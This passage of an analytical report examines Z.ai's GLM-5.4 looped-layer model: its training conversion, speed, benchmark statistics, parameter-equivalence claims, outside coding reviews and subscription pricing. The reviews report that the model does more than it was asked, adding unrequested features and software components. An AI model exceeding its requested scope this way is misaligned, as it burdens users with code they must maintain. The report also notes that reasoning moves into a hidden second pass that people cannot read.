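The conversion itself requires few new parts. The weights of all 78 layers carry over. If each gate computes one number from a hidden state of 6,144 numbers, the gates need only about 12,000 parameters in total, which is why the model's size stays at about 750 billion. Training then runs text through the 106 layer runs, measures the error in each prediction and traces it back to the weights. A looped layer contributes to the result twice, so its weights *W* receive two corrections, which the training algorithm adds up:

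correction to *W* = correction from pass 1 + correction from pass 2

A looped layer's two jobs can conflict. A change that helps layer 30 refine a state on the second pass may make it worse at handling that state on the first. Separate layers avoid this conflict because each has its own weights, and this is probably one reason looped models trained from scratch do worse. A converted model starts with layers that already do the first job well, and the gates let training introduce the second gradually.

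It is uncertain how much training the conversion took. Z.ai says it validated the design on models of one, four, 30 and 750 billion parameters, and that the looped version of the 30-billion-parameter model used about 10% more total training computation than the version without a loop. A similar share for the flagship would be about two trillion tokens, given that Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion and that each looped token takes more computation. That is about 90 times the 23 billion tokens the company used to add sparse attention, according to *GLM-5*. The larger model may have needed proportionally less. Still, a loop changes more than sparse attention does, because it gives the layers a kind of input they have never had, while sparse attention only removes some of the tokens they would have attended to.

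Conversion also limits the design. Z.ai could choose which 28 layers to repeat, but those layers were originally trained to run once, and that training had already set how work was divided among the model's layers. A model trained with a loop from the start could divide the work differently, for instance by keeping general procedures in the repeated layers and facts in the others.

### Output speed

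Z.ai reports speeds of up to 200 tokens per second at quiet times and 70 to 80 at peak load. A 10,000-token response takes 50 seconds at the highest speed and a little over two minutes at peak load. Responses slow down at busy times because the chips process many users' tokens together, and each step takes longer when there are more tokens.

The second pass slows the model down because it cannot begin until the first has finished, though how much depends on the rest of the system. If GLM-5.4 advances about five tokens at a time, as GLM-5.2 did in Z.ai's tests, it needs 40 trips through its layers to produce 200 tokens. At 200 tokens per second, each trip takes 25 milliseconds, and the 28 additional layer runs account for about 6.6 of them. Without those runs, the same system might reach 270 tokens per second. By this estimate, the loop reduces speed by a quarter, which users would notice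 less than the difference between quiet and busy hours.

Z.ai credits part of the speed to fused kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as a matrix multiplication. Normally each kernel writes its result to memory and the next one reads it back. A fused kernel does several operations and keeps the intermediate results on the chip. This helps a looped model, which has more steps per token than an ordinary model of the same size, and chips with slow memory. The chips still have to load the looped weights twice, because the 28 layers have about 270 billion parameters, far too many to stay in a chip's fast internal memory between passes.

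### Plans for a variable number of passes

GLM-5.4 gives every token two passes, regardless of difficulty. According to Maier, Z.ai's next step is to let the number of passes vary so that harder tokens get more, as the Universal Transformer and Mixture-of-Recursions already did.

A variable number of passes could make the model stronger while reducing the average compute per token. If 40% of tokens needed one pass, 40% needed two and 20% needed three, the average would be 1.8 passes, or about 100 layer runs per token, slightly fewer than the 106 that GLM-5.4 uses now. Tokens with three passes would have 134. The gain depends on how well the model recognises hard tokens, which it already seems to do to some extent, judging by the gates.

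The design of the cache would make the change easier. In many looped models, a token that stops early leaves a gap in the cache, because later tokens need keys and values from passes it never made. GLM-5.4's later pass already uses first-pass entries for all but the last 128 tokens, so the model would only have to fill gaps within that window, and it could use first-pass entries for those too. By the estimate above, each further pass would add 4.1 megabytes per session, whatever the length of the context, so memory would not be an obstacle.

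Training is the harder part. Hidden states would start growing again in a third pass unless the gates learned to control them, so the model would have to be trained with different numbers of passes, as Huginn was. Learned halting has also been unreliable in the past. Running the model efficiently would be difficult too, because chips are most efficient when they do the same work for a large batch of tokens. If a fifth of the batch needs another pass, the system has to regroup those tokens with others or leave part of its capacity idle.

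## The 30-billion-parameter experiment and the claim of 2–3-trillion-parameter performance

Z.ai's launch post supports the loop with one controlled experiment, on a model 25 times smaller than GLM-5.4. The company built two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model with the same architecture as the GLM-5 base. One runs every layer once, and the other runs a group of layers twice. Both have the same number of parameters, but the looped version took about 10% more training compute in total. Z.ai tested them with written reasoning turned on, and Maier lists the scores:

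| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Unlooped (%) | Looped (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | Competition maths for strong school students | 30 | 19.17 | 30.42 | 11.25 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, multiple choice | 198 | 47.58 | 56.26 | 8.68 |
| AA-LCR | Combining information from long documents | 100 | 40.33 | 47.67 | 7.34 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects, multiple choice | About 12,000 | 71.65 | 75.05 | 3.40 |
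| IFBench | Following precise instructions about wording and format | About 300 | 50.20 | 53.47 | 3.27 |

Le Fil IA considers the gains clearest in maths, science and long contexts, which would fit the earlier finding by Saunshi and colleagues that loops help reasoning more than memory. But the pattern depends on how the gains are measured. The MMLU-Pro score rose by less than a third as many points as the AIME25 score, though the unlooped model also had a much lower error rate on MMLU-Pro. Wrong answers fell by 14% on AIME25, 17% on GPQA-Diamond, 12% on AA-LCR, 12% on MMLU-Pro and 7% on IFBench, so the reductions are similar on all but IFBench.

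None of the five benchmarks tests factual recall alone, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the loop affects knowledge. The benchmarks also don't test programming, although Z.ai sells GLM-5.4 mainly for coding.

### How much could be chance

The gain on AIME25 amounts to between three and four more questions out of 30. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the result, is

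√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 30 questions, the standard error is 7.2 points for the unlooped model and 8.4 for the looped one. The standard error of the difference is √(7.2² + 8.4²), or about 11 points, which is as large as the gain. If Z.ai had run the test once, the AIME25 result would be very weak evidence that looping helped.

Neither Maier nor Le Fil IA mentions repeated runs, but the scores imply them. A score of 19.17% on AIME25's 30 questions would be 5.75 right answers, which is impossible in a single run. Producing both AIME25 scores takes at least eight runs, with 46 and 73 right answers out of 240. Producing both GPQA-Diamond scores takes at least five, with 471 and 557 right answers out of 990.

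| Benchmark | Gain (points) | Standard error with one run | Fewest runs that fit the scores | Standard error with that many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 11.3 | 11.1 | 8 | 3.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8.7 | 5.0 | 5 | 2.2 |
| AA-LCR | 7.3 | 7.0 | 3 | 4.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| IFBench | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5 | 1.8 |

The last column somewhat understates the uncertainty because it treats every attempt as a new question. Asking the same 30 questions eight times reduces the effect of random variation between attempts, but not the effect of which 30 questions the exam contained. The real uncertainty is probably between the two standard errors. Both models answered the same questions, which helps the comparison because a hard exam lowers both scores.

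The gain on MMLU-Pro clearly meets the usual standard of two standard errors, and the gain on GPQA-Diamond very probably does too. AIME25 is less certain, and AA-LCR and IFBench fall slightly short even in the last column. But all five scores rose, which would be unlikely by chance alone, so the looped model is almost certainly the better of the two.

Two models trained identically except for the random order of the data will differ by a few points on some benchmarks. Repeating the tests on the same models can't measure this variation, and the published comparison has only one model of each kind.

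### What the extra training could explain

The extra 10% of compute has two possible explanations. If both models trained on the same text, the loop would be the only difference between them, and its second pass would account for all the extra compute. By the earlier estimate, the loop increases compute per token by about 36%, so it would have been present for the last 28% of training (0.10/0.36).

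Alternatively, Z.ai may have used a finished model as the baseline and given only the looped version more training. In that case, 10% more compute would allow training on about 7% more text, which the baseline was never trained on. Maier notes that this additional training might explain the shorter answers just as well as the loop does. The same problem applies to the scores.

Training on 7% more text of average quality would make little difference. In the formula that Schwethelm and colleagues fitted, the part of the loss that depends on data shrinks as *D*^−β. If β is about 0.3, a typical value, 7% more text reduces that part by 2%. But developers often save their best data for the end of training, and a small amount of good maths data can raise a maths score a lot.

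Z.ai could find out how much of the gain came from the loop by giving the unlooped model the same further text and compute. Sean McLeish's team made that comparison in 2025 and the looped models did better at maths, so the loop probably caused at least part of Z.ai's gain. It is hard to tell how much, especially since Z.ai ran the experiment itself and chose which results to publish.

### Shorter answers that cost more

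The looped model also wrote 14.9% less on MMLU-Pro, 11.7% less on GPQA-Diamond and 2% less on AIME25, according to Le Fil IA. Most of the reduction came from the chain of thought. Z.ai concludes that some of the reasoning has moved from written tokens into the second pass, where people cannot read it. Thinking Machines similarly says, in a passage Willison quotes, that looping lets Inkling 2 Mini "reach the right answer with fewer tokens".

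This is plausible, but AIME25 doesn't fit it well. Competition maths needs long chains of reasoning, so it should give the loop the most written reasoning to replace, yet AIME25 showed the smallest reduction. Perhaps the looped model used the extra depth there to get further with problems that the other model would have got wrong at about the same length.

The higher scores may also explain part of the reduction, because models tend to write more when they are stuck. If wrong answers on GPQA-Diamond were twice as long as right ones, raising the score from 47.58% to 56.26% would shorten the average answer by about 6%, or half of the reduction that Z.ai found, even if no right or wrong answer got shorter. A better comparison would include only the questions that both models answered correctly.

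Whatever the cause, the shorter answers do not pay for the second pass. If each token costs 36% more and an answer on GPQA-Diamond has 11.7% fewer tokens, the answer costs

1.36 × (1 − 0.117) = 1.20

times as much compute, or about 20% more. Break-even would require answers 26% shorter.

| Benchmark | Change in answer length | Change in compute per answer | Change in compute per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
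| MMLU-Pro | −14.9% | +16% | +10% |
| GPQA-Diamond | −11.7% | +20% | +2% |
| AIME25 | −2% | +33% | −16% |

The last column shows the compute used per correct answer. The loop lowers this figure on competition maths, leaves it roughly unchanged on graduate science and raises it on MMLU-Pro, whose questions are broader and easier.

These figures assume that the 30-billion-parameter model loops the same share of its layers as GLM-5.4, which loops 28 of 78. If it loops half of them, each token takes 50% more compute and an answer on GPQA-Diamond takes 32% more. The figures also leave out the prompt, which takes more compute to process and does not get shorter. This omission hardly matters for a maths problem of a few lines. On AA-LCR, which has around 100,000 tokens of documents per question, the prompt accounts for most of the compute, so shorter answers save almost none.

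*智谱GLM-5.4 Loop架构突破 参数不增性能跃升* (中财网, 2026) gives investors a more favourable account, summarising analysts' notes that put the output reduction at 10% to 15% and treat it as a more efficient use of computing power. The looped model does use memory more efficiently, since it gets better results from the same number of parameters. But it still needs more arithmetic for each answer, and the reported reduction does not imply that GLM-5.4 writes less than its predecessor. According to *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (罗, 2026), Z.ai warns that the model easily slips into very long thinking, but defends this on the grounds that the extra thinking keeps improving the results.

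### What "comparable" could mean

Maier quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.4 reaches "intelligence levels comparable to 2T-3T parameter models". In the slightly stronger Chinese announcement, as 罗 reports it, Z.ai says the model's intelligence has reached the two-to-three-trillion-parameter class. Z.ai doesn't name a test or a larger model used for comparison in either version.

If the claim concerns knowledge, it is almost certainly wrong, because a second pass adds no facts. The claim is also hard to defend for text prediction, which draws on knowledge and reasoning together. Each of the 28 looped layers has about 9.9 billion parameters if GLM-5.4 keeps GLM-5's dimensions, so the loop holds 277 billion and the rest of the model 467 billion. The formula of Schwethelm and colleagues then gives these equivalents:

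| Value of a second pass | Calculation (billions) | Equivalent ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| As measured (φ = 0.46) | 467 + 1.38 × 277 | 850 billion parameters |
| With hyperconnections (φ = 0.65) | 467 + 1.57 × 277 | 900 billion parameters |
| As good as 28 new layers (φ = 1) | 467 + 2 × 277 | 1.02 trillion parameters |

Each looped parameter would have to count 5.5 times to reach two trillion, but the model uses it only twice. The first two rows are rough estimates because the formula comes from small models that had no experts and were looped from the start of training. The third row hardly depends on the formula, since it is the model's size with 28 new layers instead of a loop.

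Z.ai's claim is strongest if it is about reasoning. In Saunshi and colleagues' experiments, 12 layers run twice did better at maths than 24 separate layers, so the trillion in the third row is not a strict limit for reasoning. Z.ai could therefore be right that GLM-5.4 reasons as well as some models of two trillion parameters, particularly ones with fewer layer runs. But that would be a claim about depth, which is confusing to express as a number of parameters.

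The claim might also refer to an overall index like that of Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* lists the index's nine evaluations, which include professional tasks, command-line work, scientific programming and AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Only two of the nine, GPQA-Diamond and AA-LCR, were also in Z.ai's 30-billion-parameter experiment.

### Why the number of parameters is a poor yardstick

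Z.ai's own models show how loosely an index score depends on size. The scores for GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), and the score for the smaller August model from the evaluator's page *GLM-5.3-Flash*. (The two August scores use a slightly revised version of the index.)

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index score |
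|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 (April) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 40 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 51 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (August) | 320 billion | 18 billion | 57 |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 60 |

The flagship's index score rose 20 points within four months, with no increase in parameters. GLM-5.3-Flash has less than half the parameters of GLM-5.2 and scores six points higher. If "comparable to a model of two trillion parameters" means an equal index score, whether the claim is true depends mostly on when the larger model came out and how well its developer trained it. GLM-5.3, which has no loop, may already have matched some models of that size.

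A higher score can also come from longer reasoning. GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher than GLM-5.1, but Artificial Analysis found that it also wrote 65% more text per task, about 43,000 tokens compared with 26,000.

For mixture-of-experts models, it is unclear whether to compare total or active parameters. A two-trillion-parameter model might use 30 billion parameters per token or 100 billion, and there is no reason to expect those two models to be equally capable. GLM-5.4 applies roughly 54 billion per token, counting the looped ones twice, so it would do more computation per token than the first model and about half as much as the second.

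A claim of equivalence is useful only if the looped model is compared with ordinary models of several sizes, all with the same training data, post-training and proportion of active parameters. Plotting their scores against size would show how large an ordinary model must be to match the looped one. Z.ai's claim implies that a looped model performs like an unlooped model 2.7 to 4 times its size, so a 30-billion-parameter looped model should match an unlooped one with 80 to 120 billion parameters. The published experiment doesn't include an unlooped model of that size. It shows that a looped model beats an unlooped one of the same size, which can't be converted into an equivalent number of parameters.

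This test need not be expensive. Z.ai says it also validated the design at one and four billion parameters, so it may already have a looped one-billion-parameter model and an unlooped four-billion-parameter model. Comparing the two would directly test the upper end of the claim, if they were trained the same way.

### From 30 billion to 750 billion

Maier found that Z.ai published scores from the experiment only for the 30-billion-parameter model. Without scores for the other sizes, readers can't see the trend across sizes, which would be the best guide to the flagship's performance. If the loop added five points at one billion parameters, seven at four billion and nine at 30 billion, one could reasonably expect it to help at 750 billion too. If the gains shrank as the models got larger, the 30-billion-parameter result would be a poor guide. "Validated" might also mean only that training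 remained stable and the looped model did not get worse.

There is some reason to think the benefit carries over to larger models. Saunshi and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of layer runs added about the same number of points. Going from 78 runs to 106 is a little under half a doubling, and a smaller model that looped the same share of its layers would increase its runs by the same proportion. By that rule, both models would gain about the same number of points. But the rule comes from models of at most a billion parameters and from much easier tasks.

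The unlooped model's low scores are a stronger reason for doubt. It solved fewer than one in five of the AIME25 problems, which is very weak for a reasoning model of its size in 2026. Z.ai probably gave both test models only brief post-training, enough to compare them but far less than a finished product gets. A model trained this way makes many mistakes in its written reasoning, and an extra pass can prevent some of them. After thorough reinforcement learning, the model may avoid the same mistakes by checking its work in writing, so the loop would help less.

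There is also less room to improve. GLM-5.2 scored 89% on GPQA-Diamond and 71% on AA-LCR in Artificial Analysis's tests. Gaining 8.7 points on GPQA-Diamond would mean eliminating almost four-fifths of its remaining errors, whereas the loop eliminated a sixth of the small model's errors. Eliminating a sixth of GLM-5.2's errors would raise its score by about two points. That would be useful, but less than one would expect from a model three or four times as large, and because the benchmark has only 198 questions, detecting the gain would take many runs.

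The experiment supports a much more modest claim than Z.ai's, namely that adding a loop late in training improves a small, lightly trained model but requires more computation per answer. A fairly direct test of the larger claim may come soon. According to the analysts' notes that 中财网 summarises, Z.ai plans to release a flagship of about three trillion parameters in December 2026. If GLM-5.4 performs like a model of that size, the new model should not beat it by much, unless it also has better data or a loop. If looping were a full substitute for parameters, Z.ai would have little reason to build a model four times as large, particularly on chips with limited memory.

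## How well GLM-5.4 codes, and how long it takes

Z.ai usually publishes benchmark scores with a new model, but it released GLM-5.4 without a table of them. When it launched GLM-5.3 in August, it showed a rise from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal-Bench (presumably the newer version 3.0), according to a reviewer in *实测智谱GLM5.4｜雷霆大思考*, published on the Chinese business news site 钛媒体. IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) covers GLM-5.4's API launch on 2 December and repeats the claim about two to three trillion parameters, but its text gives no scores. Mistral also gave none when it began hosting the model that day. Much of the early evidence about GLM-5.4's coding therefore comes from one chart by Z.ai and from reviewers who set the model their own tasks.

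### Z.ai's comparison with GLM-5.3

The chart is in Z.ai's developer documentation and compares GLM-5.4 with GLM-5.3. According to Maier, GLM-5.4 won 51.1% of the comparisons, tied 25.7% and lost 23.1%. Without the ties, it won

51.1 / (51.1 + 23.1) = 69%

of the comparisons. If a tie counts as half a win, its score is 64%, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 points in chess ratings. GLM-5.3 had led GLM-5.2 by 261 points on Artificial Analysis's professional tasks, or about 82% by the same formula. The tasks may be very different, but the chart gives no sign of an unusually large step between generations.

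Z.ai did not state the number of comparisons, but with ordinary rounding, the three percentages require at least 268 (137 wins, 69 ties and 62 losses). With 268 comparisons, 199 would be decided, and the 69% win rate among them would have a standard error of about 3.3 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The uncertainty would be larger if Z.ai ran a few dozen tasks several times each, because the results would then depend on which tasks it had picked.

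The choice of tasks also matters because GLM-5.3 cannot read images, so GLM-5.4 would easily win any task that starts from a screenshot, whether or not the loop helps it write better code. Z.ai didn't identify the judge. Both human and language-model judges can favour the more elaborate of two results, and language-model judges often prefer longer answers. A win counts the same on the chart whether the model needed twenty minutes or six hours.

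### Where GLM-5.3 stood among other models

A win rate against GLM-5.3 is easier to interpret if you know how good GLM-5.3 was. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index of general ability in October, and 60% of the new version is based on tests whose questions or answers are private, so developers can't train on them, even by accident. The scores for the last three models in this table come from 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*.

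| Model | Developer | Index score, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 32 |

GLM-5.3 had scored 60 on an earlier version of the index, but the two versions use different scales, so the drop does not mean that the model got worse. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leading closed model did widen, from three points on the previous version to 12 on the new one. GLM-5.3 was 26 points behind the leader on the new version, and GLM-5.4 would need to score 14 points more than GLM-5.3 to match Kimi K3.1 Pro.

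The 30-billion-parameter experiment gives little evidence of how GLM-5.4 would do on this index, which no longer includes GPQA-Diamond or AA-LCR. About 15% of the score depends on stored facts. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10%, and knowledge questions make up half of HLE-Diamond, an expert-level exam that counts for another 10%. GLM-5.3 answered 34% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, well below other top models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The loop adds no facts, so it is more likely to help with the rest of the index, which is mostly hard scientific problems and long tasks that use tools.

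Coding makes up a quarter of the index, and most of that comes from FrontierCode 2.0. It has 132 tasks from real open-source projects and grades each change on whether the project's maintainer would accept it. 杨 explains that the change has to work, stay within its scope, match the project's style and not put other features at risk. Failing a single essential check gives the task a score of zero. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, more than any other model whose weights were available at the time, including GLM-5.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 25.5%. A score for GLM-5.4 on this benchmark would be much more informative than the win rate, particularly because reviewers found that the model tends to add things nobody asked for.

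### Generalized Coding

Z.ai also promotes GLM-5.4 for work beyond software development. It uses "Generalized Coding" (泛 Coding in Chinese) for the idea that a model can make films, mechanical parts or buildings by writing code that produces them. Mistral describes code in this approach as "the foundation for solving a much wider range of tasks".

This is possible because many design programs accept scripts. For example, a Python script can control FreeCAD, a free program for designing mechanical parts. To design a robot arm, a model can write a script that sets the length of each segment and the position of each joint. FreeCAD then builds the arm, and a model that accepts images can check a picture of the result and, if a joint is in the wrong place, correct its position in the script. Image input is therefore a large part of what makes Generalized Coding practical.

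Z.ai published four demonstrations, which Maier lists:

- a six-axis robot arm modelled in FreeCAD
- a complete game
- an interactive 3D scene built from shaders, small programs that calculate the colour of each pixel
- a music video with its own narration, produced through code

Such results are easier to change than those of a model that generates pictures or video directly. If a figure in a film is wrong, the user can correct it in the code and render the film again without changing anything else.

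As with GLM-5.1's vector database, Z.ai chose which runs to show, so the demonstrations prove only that the model can produce such things at least once. Suppose a model succeeds at a task one time in five. The chance that ten attempts include at least one success is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

so a company with a little patience would very probably get its video. Some faults are also invisible in a video. Viewers can judge a music video by watching it, but they can't tell whether the segments of a robot arm would collide or whether its joints could carry a load. An engineer would need the FreeCAD file for that.

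### Tasks set by outside reviewers

In *实测GLM-5.4*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, 李 (2026) compared GLM-5.4 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 17 November. Both models had to build a 3D exhibition hall from a photograph of Shenzhen's civic centre, write a 12-turn trading game and make a 60-second explanatory film. The testers then asked for a round of changes to each piece. For the hall, the models had to double the area of one section, leave the rest of the layout alone and update all the files to match.

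GLM-5.4's work on the hall is a good example of Generalized Coding. It coded the building in Three.js, a library for 3D graphics in a web browser, and used the same layout data to draw a plan with dimensions. It exported the 3D model and loaded it into the design program Blender, where it checked the structure and materials and saved the project.

The testers preferred GLM-5.4's version of all three pieces to GPT-6.2 Astra's. Its hall had a city in the background and more striking lighting at night. Its game showed the map, orders and stock on one screen, while players of GPT-6.2 Astra's version had to scroll. They liked the movement and the transitions between scenes in GLM-5.4's film, but found the large headings and simple charts in GPT-6.2 Astra's easier to read. Both films had the required length and resolution, and correctly showed the time for a process falling from five days to four,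 a 20% reduction.

These preferences are mostly about design, on which testers can easily disagree, and they are based on one piece of work per model and task. The testers chose the three tasks before they saw the results, so unlike the examples in Z.ai's videos, the tasks could not have been selected because GLM-5.4 did well on them. GLM-5.4 finished all three, but a model that succeeds only 37% of the time would do the same about one time in twenty.

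The reviewer in 钛媒体, a heavy user of GLM-5.3-Flash, was somewhat disappointed with GLM-5.4. He compared it with GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. The first task was to build a 3D gym with a sensible layout. GLM-5.4 produced the most equipment and clearly separated areas, but it spent more than ten minutes reasoning before it started, much of that time on trees and roads outside the gym. GLM-5.3's version had less equipment, and the picture flickered, which the model didn't detect or fix. GPT-6.2 Sol's version had even less equipment but the smoothest display. GPT-6.2 Sol also added a web page explaining the design, and finished the whole job in about ten minutes.

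The second task was to recreate the Hanging Gardens of Babylon. GLM-5.4 built the most complete scene, with terraces, waterfalls, canals and a surrounding desert city. The reviewer first thought its blue glazed walls were a mistake, then found that Babylon's Ishtar Gate had blue glazed tiles. In GLM-5.3's version, a waterfall flowed upwards. However, GLM-5.4 took more than two hours, while GPT-6.2 Sol took less than twenty minutes.

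For the third task, the reviewer recorded a video while scrolling through the website of the American AI company xAI and asked GLM-5.4 to copy the site. The model returned a complete page, again very slowly. According to the reviewer, Z.ai says the model accepts video. The result suggests that it does, at least through the coding subscription, but the coding tool might have converted the recording to still images first.

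In both articles, GLM-5.4 tended to do more than its competitors. The extra work can be welcome in an exhibition hall, but the 钛媒体 reviewer points out that unnecessary software components have to be maintained for years. Both articles set tasks that began with an empty project, so neither tested how well GLM-5.4 changes existing code, which takes up much of a professional developer's day.

Willison ran a much smaller test, asking models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The model has to write the picture as code for lines and shapes, working out where the wheels, frame and legs go. GLM-5.4 made one drawing at each of three effort levels, and Willison found the one at the highest level "not great". The pelican was recognisable, but the front of the frame was wrong and the bicycle did not look as if it could steer. GLM-5.3's drawings were of similar quality at all three levels. The drawings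 show no obvious improvement on a short task that depends on spatial planning, though there are too few of them to rank the models.

### Where the hours went

The YouTube reviewer AICodeKing ran GLM-5.4 on KingBench 4, a set of six coding tasks, and TechRepublic reported the results. Maier notes that GLM-5.4 at its highest effort level took about four times as long as Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

The number of requests explains the difference. A coding agent works through a series of requests to the model. In each one, the coding tool sends the model the task and the history so far, and the model thinks and then answers or asks for an action, such as editing a file or running a test. The tool carries out the action and sends the result with the next request. The total time is therefore

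total time = number of requests × average time per request

李 gives the same figures for the trading game, along with the number of tokens written.

| | GLM-5.4 | Competitor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **KingBench 4, against Gemini 4 Neon** | | | |
| Minutes | 431 | 109 | 4.0 |
| Requests | 1,128 | 244 | 4.6 |
| Seconds per request | 22.9 | 26.7 | 0.9 |
| **Trading game, against GPT-6.2 Astra** | | | |
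| Minutes | 385 | 20.7 | 18.6 |
| Requests | 183 | 39 | 4.7 |
| Seconds per request | 126 | 32 | 4.0 |
| Tokens written | 516,000 | 26,000 | 20 |
| Tokens written per second | 22 | 21 | 1.1 |

GLM-5.4 took seven hours to finish KingBench 4 because it made 4.6 times as many requests as Gemini 4 Neon. It was slightly faster per request, and if it had made only 244 requests, as Gemini did, it would have finished in 93 minutes, ahead of Gemini.

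In the trading game, the ratio of requests was almost the same, but each request also took four times as long because GLM-5.4 wrote about four times as much per request. Both models averaged just over 20 tokens per second over the whole job. GLM-5.4 took 19 times as long because it wrote 20 times as much.

The loop can explain only a small part of this. By the earlier estimate, GLM-5.4 would generate text about 35% faster without its second pass. Even if the whole job had sped up by that much, the game would still have taken more than four and a half hours.

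The average of 22 tokens per second is also far below the 70 to 80 that Z.ai reports for peak load. At 75 tokens per second, writing 516,000 tokens would take a little under two hours. The other four and a half hours must have been spent running tools, reading the growing history or waiting for a busy service. 李's timing excludes waits caused by interruptions but includes slow responses. The 钛媒体 reviewer also suspected that Z.ai was limiting the new model's speed, since Chinese developers are short of computing power. More chips may therefore remove part of the delay, but they will not reduce the number of tokens the model writes.

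These results aren't a fair ranking of the models. The KingBench 4 runs used different tools and settings, and in Leiphone's test GLM-5.4 ran in Z.ai's ZCode while GPT-6.2 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex. One tool may let a model edit five files in a single request, while another requires five requests. Tools also differ in how often they prompt the model to check its work. A fair comparison would run both models in the same tool and report how many tasks each solved in a given time.

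### Marathon thinking

Z.ai warned at launch about overlong reasoning, which it calls "marathon thinking". The model gets stuck reflecting and correcting itself for long stretches. In the trading game, for example, it might plan the layout, re-examine it, consider another, return to the first and check the same rule a third time.

Z.ai may be right that the extra thinking improves the results, but time matters to users as well as accuracy per attempt. In the time GLM-5.4 took to write one trading game, GPT-6.2 Astra could have written 18, and the testers could have picked the best. Long thinking is easier to justify when a single attempt is unlikely to succeed and mistakes are hard to spot, as with a subtle fault in a large program. A quick first version is usually more useful for work that benefits from several rounds of feedback. 李 makes this point about creative work, where each delay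 holds up the next revision and someone has to monitor the run.

GLM-5.4's long thinking may come from post-training rather than looping, which made answers slightly shorter in the small experiment. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for finishing a task, so if a tenth check raises the success rate even slightly, training can teach the model to check ten times unless the developer also penalises length. GLM-5.3, which has no loop, was already wordy. It wrote 170 million tokens on the older version of the index, compared with a median of 72 million for similar models, according to Artificial Analysis. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it used about 75,000 tokens per task on Z.ai's own Code Bench at its highest effort level. GLM-5.4 averaged nearly 500,000 on Leiphone's three tasks, but those were larger jobs that included a round of changes, so the two figures don't show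 how much wordier the model has become.

Users can limit the thinking by choosing an effort level. GLM-5.4 has three, low, high and max, like GLM-5.3.

It is hard to say how much time a lower level would save. The level controls how much the model reasons but does not directly cap the number of requests, which accounted for the whole delay on KingBench 4. A lower level would help there only if it also made the model check its work less often. The obvious test is to run the same tasks at all three levels and compare quality and time. If "high" gives nearly the same results in a quarter of the time, users can switch to it and avoid the long waits, but if quality drops sharply, they will have to accept those waits to get GLM-5.4's best work.

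Maier suggests that a variable number of passes, Z.ai's next planned step, would also test whether the model's very long thinking can be controlled. The connection is indirect, because fewer passes on easy tokens would reduce the computation per token, but GLM-5.4 is slow mainly because it writes so many tokens. More passes on hard tokens could shorten the thinking only if the model stopped writing out what it had already worked out internally, which would probably take further training with a reward for brevity.

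## 23 November to 2 December 2026: from the Coding Plan subscription to the open API

GLM-5.4's long reasoning makes it slower and more expensive to use. Subscribers to the GLM Coding Plan pay a fixed fee for a usage quota, while API customers pay for every token. For the first nine days after release, developers needed the subscription to use the model in their coding tools.

### What the Coding Plan includes

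The plan has three tiers for individuals. Z.ai measures usage in credits and limits them both per five hours and per week. The yuan prices below come from 金融界's *智谱入驻天猫卖Token，Pro档月费涨至538元，为原价3.6倍* (2026), and the quotas come from Z.ai's plan page, *Overview*, as it stood before GLM-5.4.

| | Lite | Pro | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price earlier in 2026 (yuan) | 49 | 149 | 469 |
| Monthly price, September 2026 (yuan) | 118 | 538 | 1,078 |
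| Credits per five hours | 2,000 | 12,000 | 28,000 |
| Credits per week | 10,000 | 60,000 | 140,000 |
| Z.ai's estimate for GLM-5.3 at a 95% cache hit rate (million tokens per week) | 48–97 | 290–580 | 676–1,352 |

金融界 reports the weekly credits as monthly, which understates the plan's allowance by a factor of about four. Outside China, prices start at $18 a month for Lite. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions*, converts 149 yuan to $22. At that rate, Pro costs about $79 and Max about $159.

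For GLM-5.3, Z.ai calculates the credits as

credits = (6.9 × new input + 1.7 × cached input + 24 × output) / 10,000

with all three amounts in tokens. Cached input is cheap because Z.ai still has the key-value cache for that part of the agent's history, so its chips don't have to process it again.

Models use half as many credits outside peak hours, which are 14:00 to 18:00 Singapore time on weekdays. The half rate therefore applies for 148 of the week's 168 hours. Peak hours cover most of the working afternoon in China, but in New York they fall between 1:00 and 5:00 a.m. in winter.

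Each tier's weekly quota is five times its five-hour quota, so an agent that keeps hitting the five-hour limit can use up a week's credits in about a day. The subscriber then has to wait, because Z.ai does not charge further use to the account balance.

### From $3 to $18 a month

An early offer priced Coding Plan Lite at $9 a quarter, or $3 a month, until about 11 February 2026 (PG, 2026, *Is the GLM Coding Plan Lite still available for $9 per quarter*). By April, Lite cost $18.

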